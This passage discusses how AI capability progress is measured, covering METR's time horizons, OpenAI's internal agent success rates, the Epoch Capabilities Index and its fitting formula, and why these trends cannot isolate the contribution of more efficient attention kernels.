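Success on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside AI companies shows much shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, the 50% horizon is a few hours at most. But both success rates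 had risen rapidly, from 23% and 13% in March.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI developed the method behind it with Google DeepMind. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit the results:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

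A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common.

Epoch AI found similar accelerations in METR's time horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

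The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the ECI. In August 2026, it estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year. At that rate, a kernel that increases effective compute 1.3-fold would add 1.6 points if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.1 points if it grows 40-fold.

Nobody could identify the effect of more efficient attention from published ECI scores. An exact attention kernel doesn't change a model's answers, so it can raise the ECI only indirectly, for example by making a larger training run affordable, and the improvement then looks like the result of more compute. Sparse attention and smaller caches can help a model reason for longer, but new models usually also have better data and more reinforcement learning, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the attention changes.

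METR's time horizon might respond more to efficient attention than Epoch AI's trend does, since agents produce a lot of text during a long task. However, METR tests finished models and doesn't compare versions that differ only in attention, so its trend can't be used to measure how much efficient attention has contributed. Epoch AI's trend can't either. Its method can detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months in simulated data, but it would give the same result whether the cause was a better kernel, better data or more chips.
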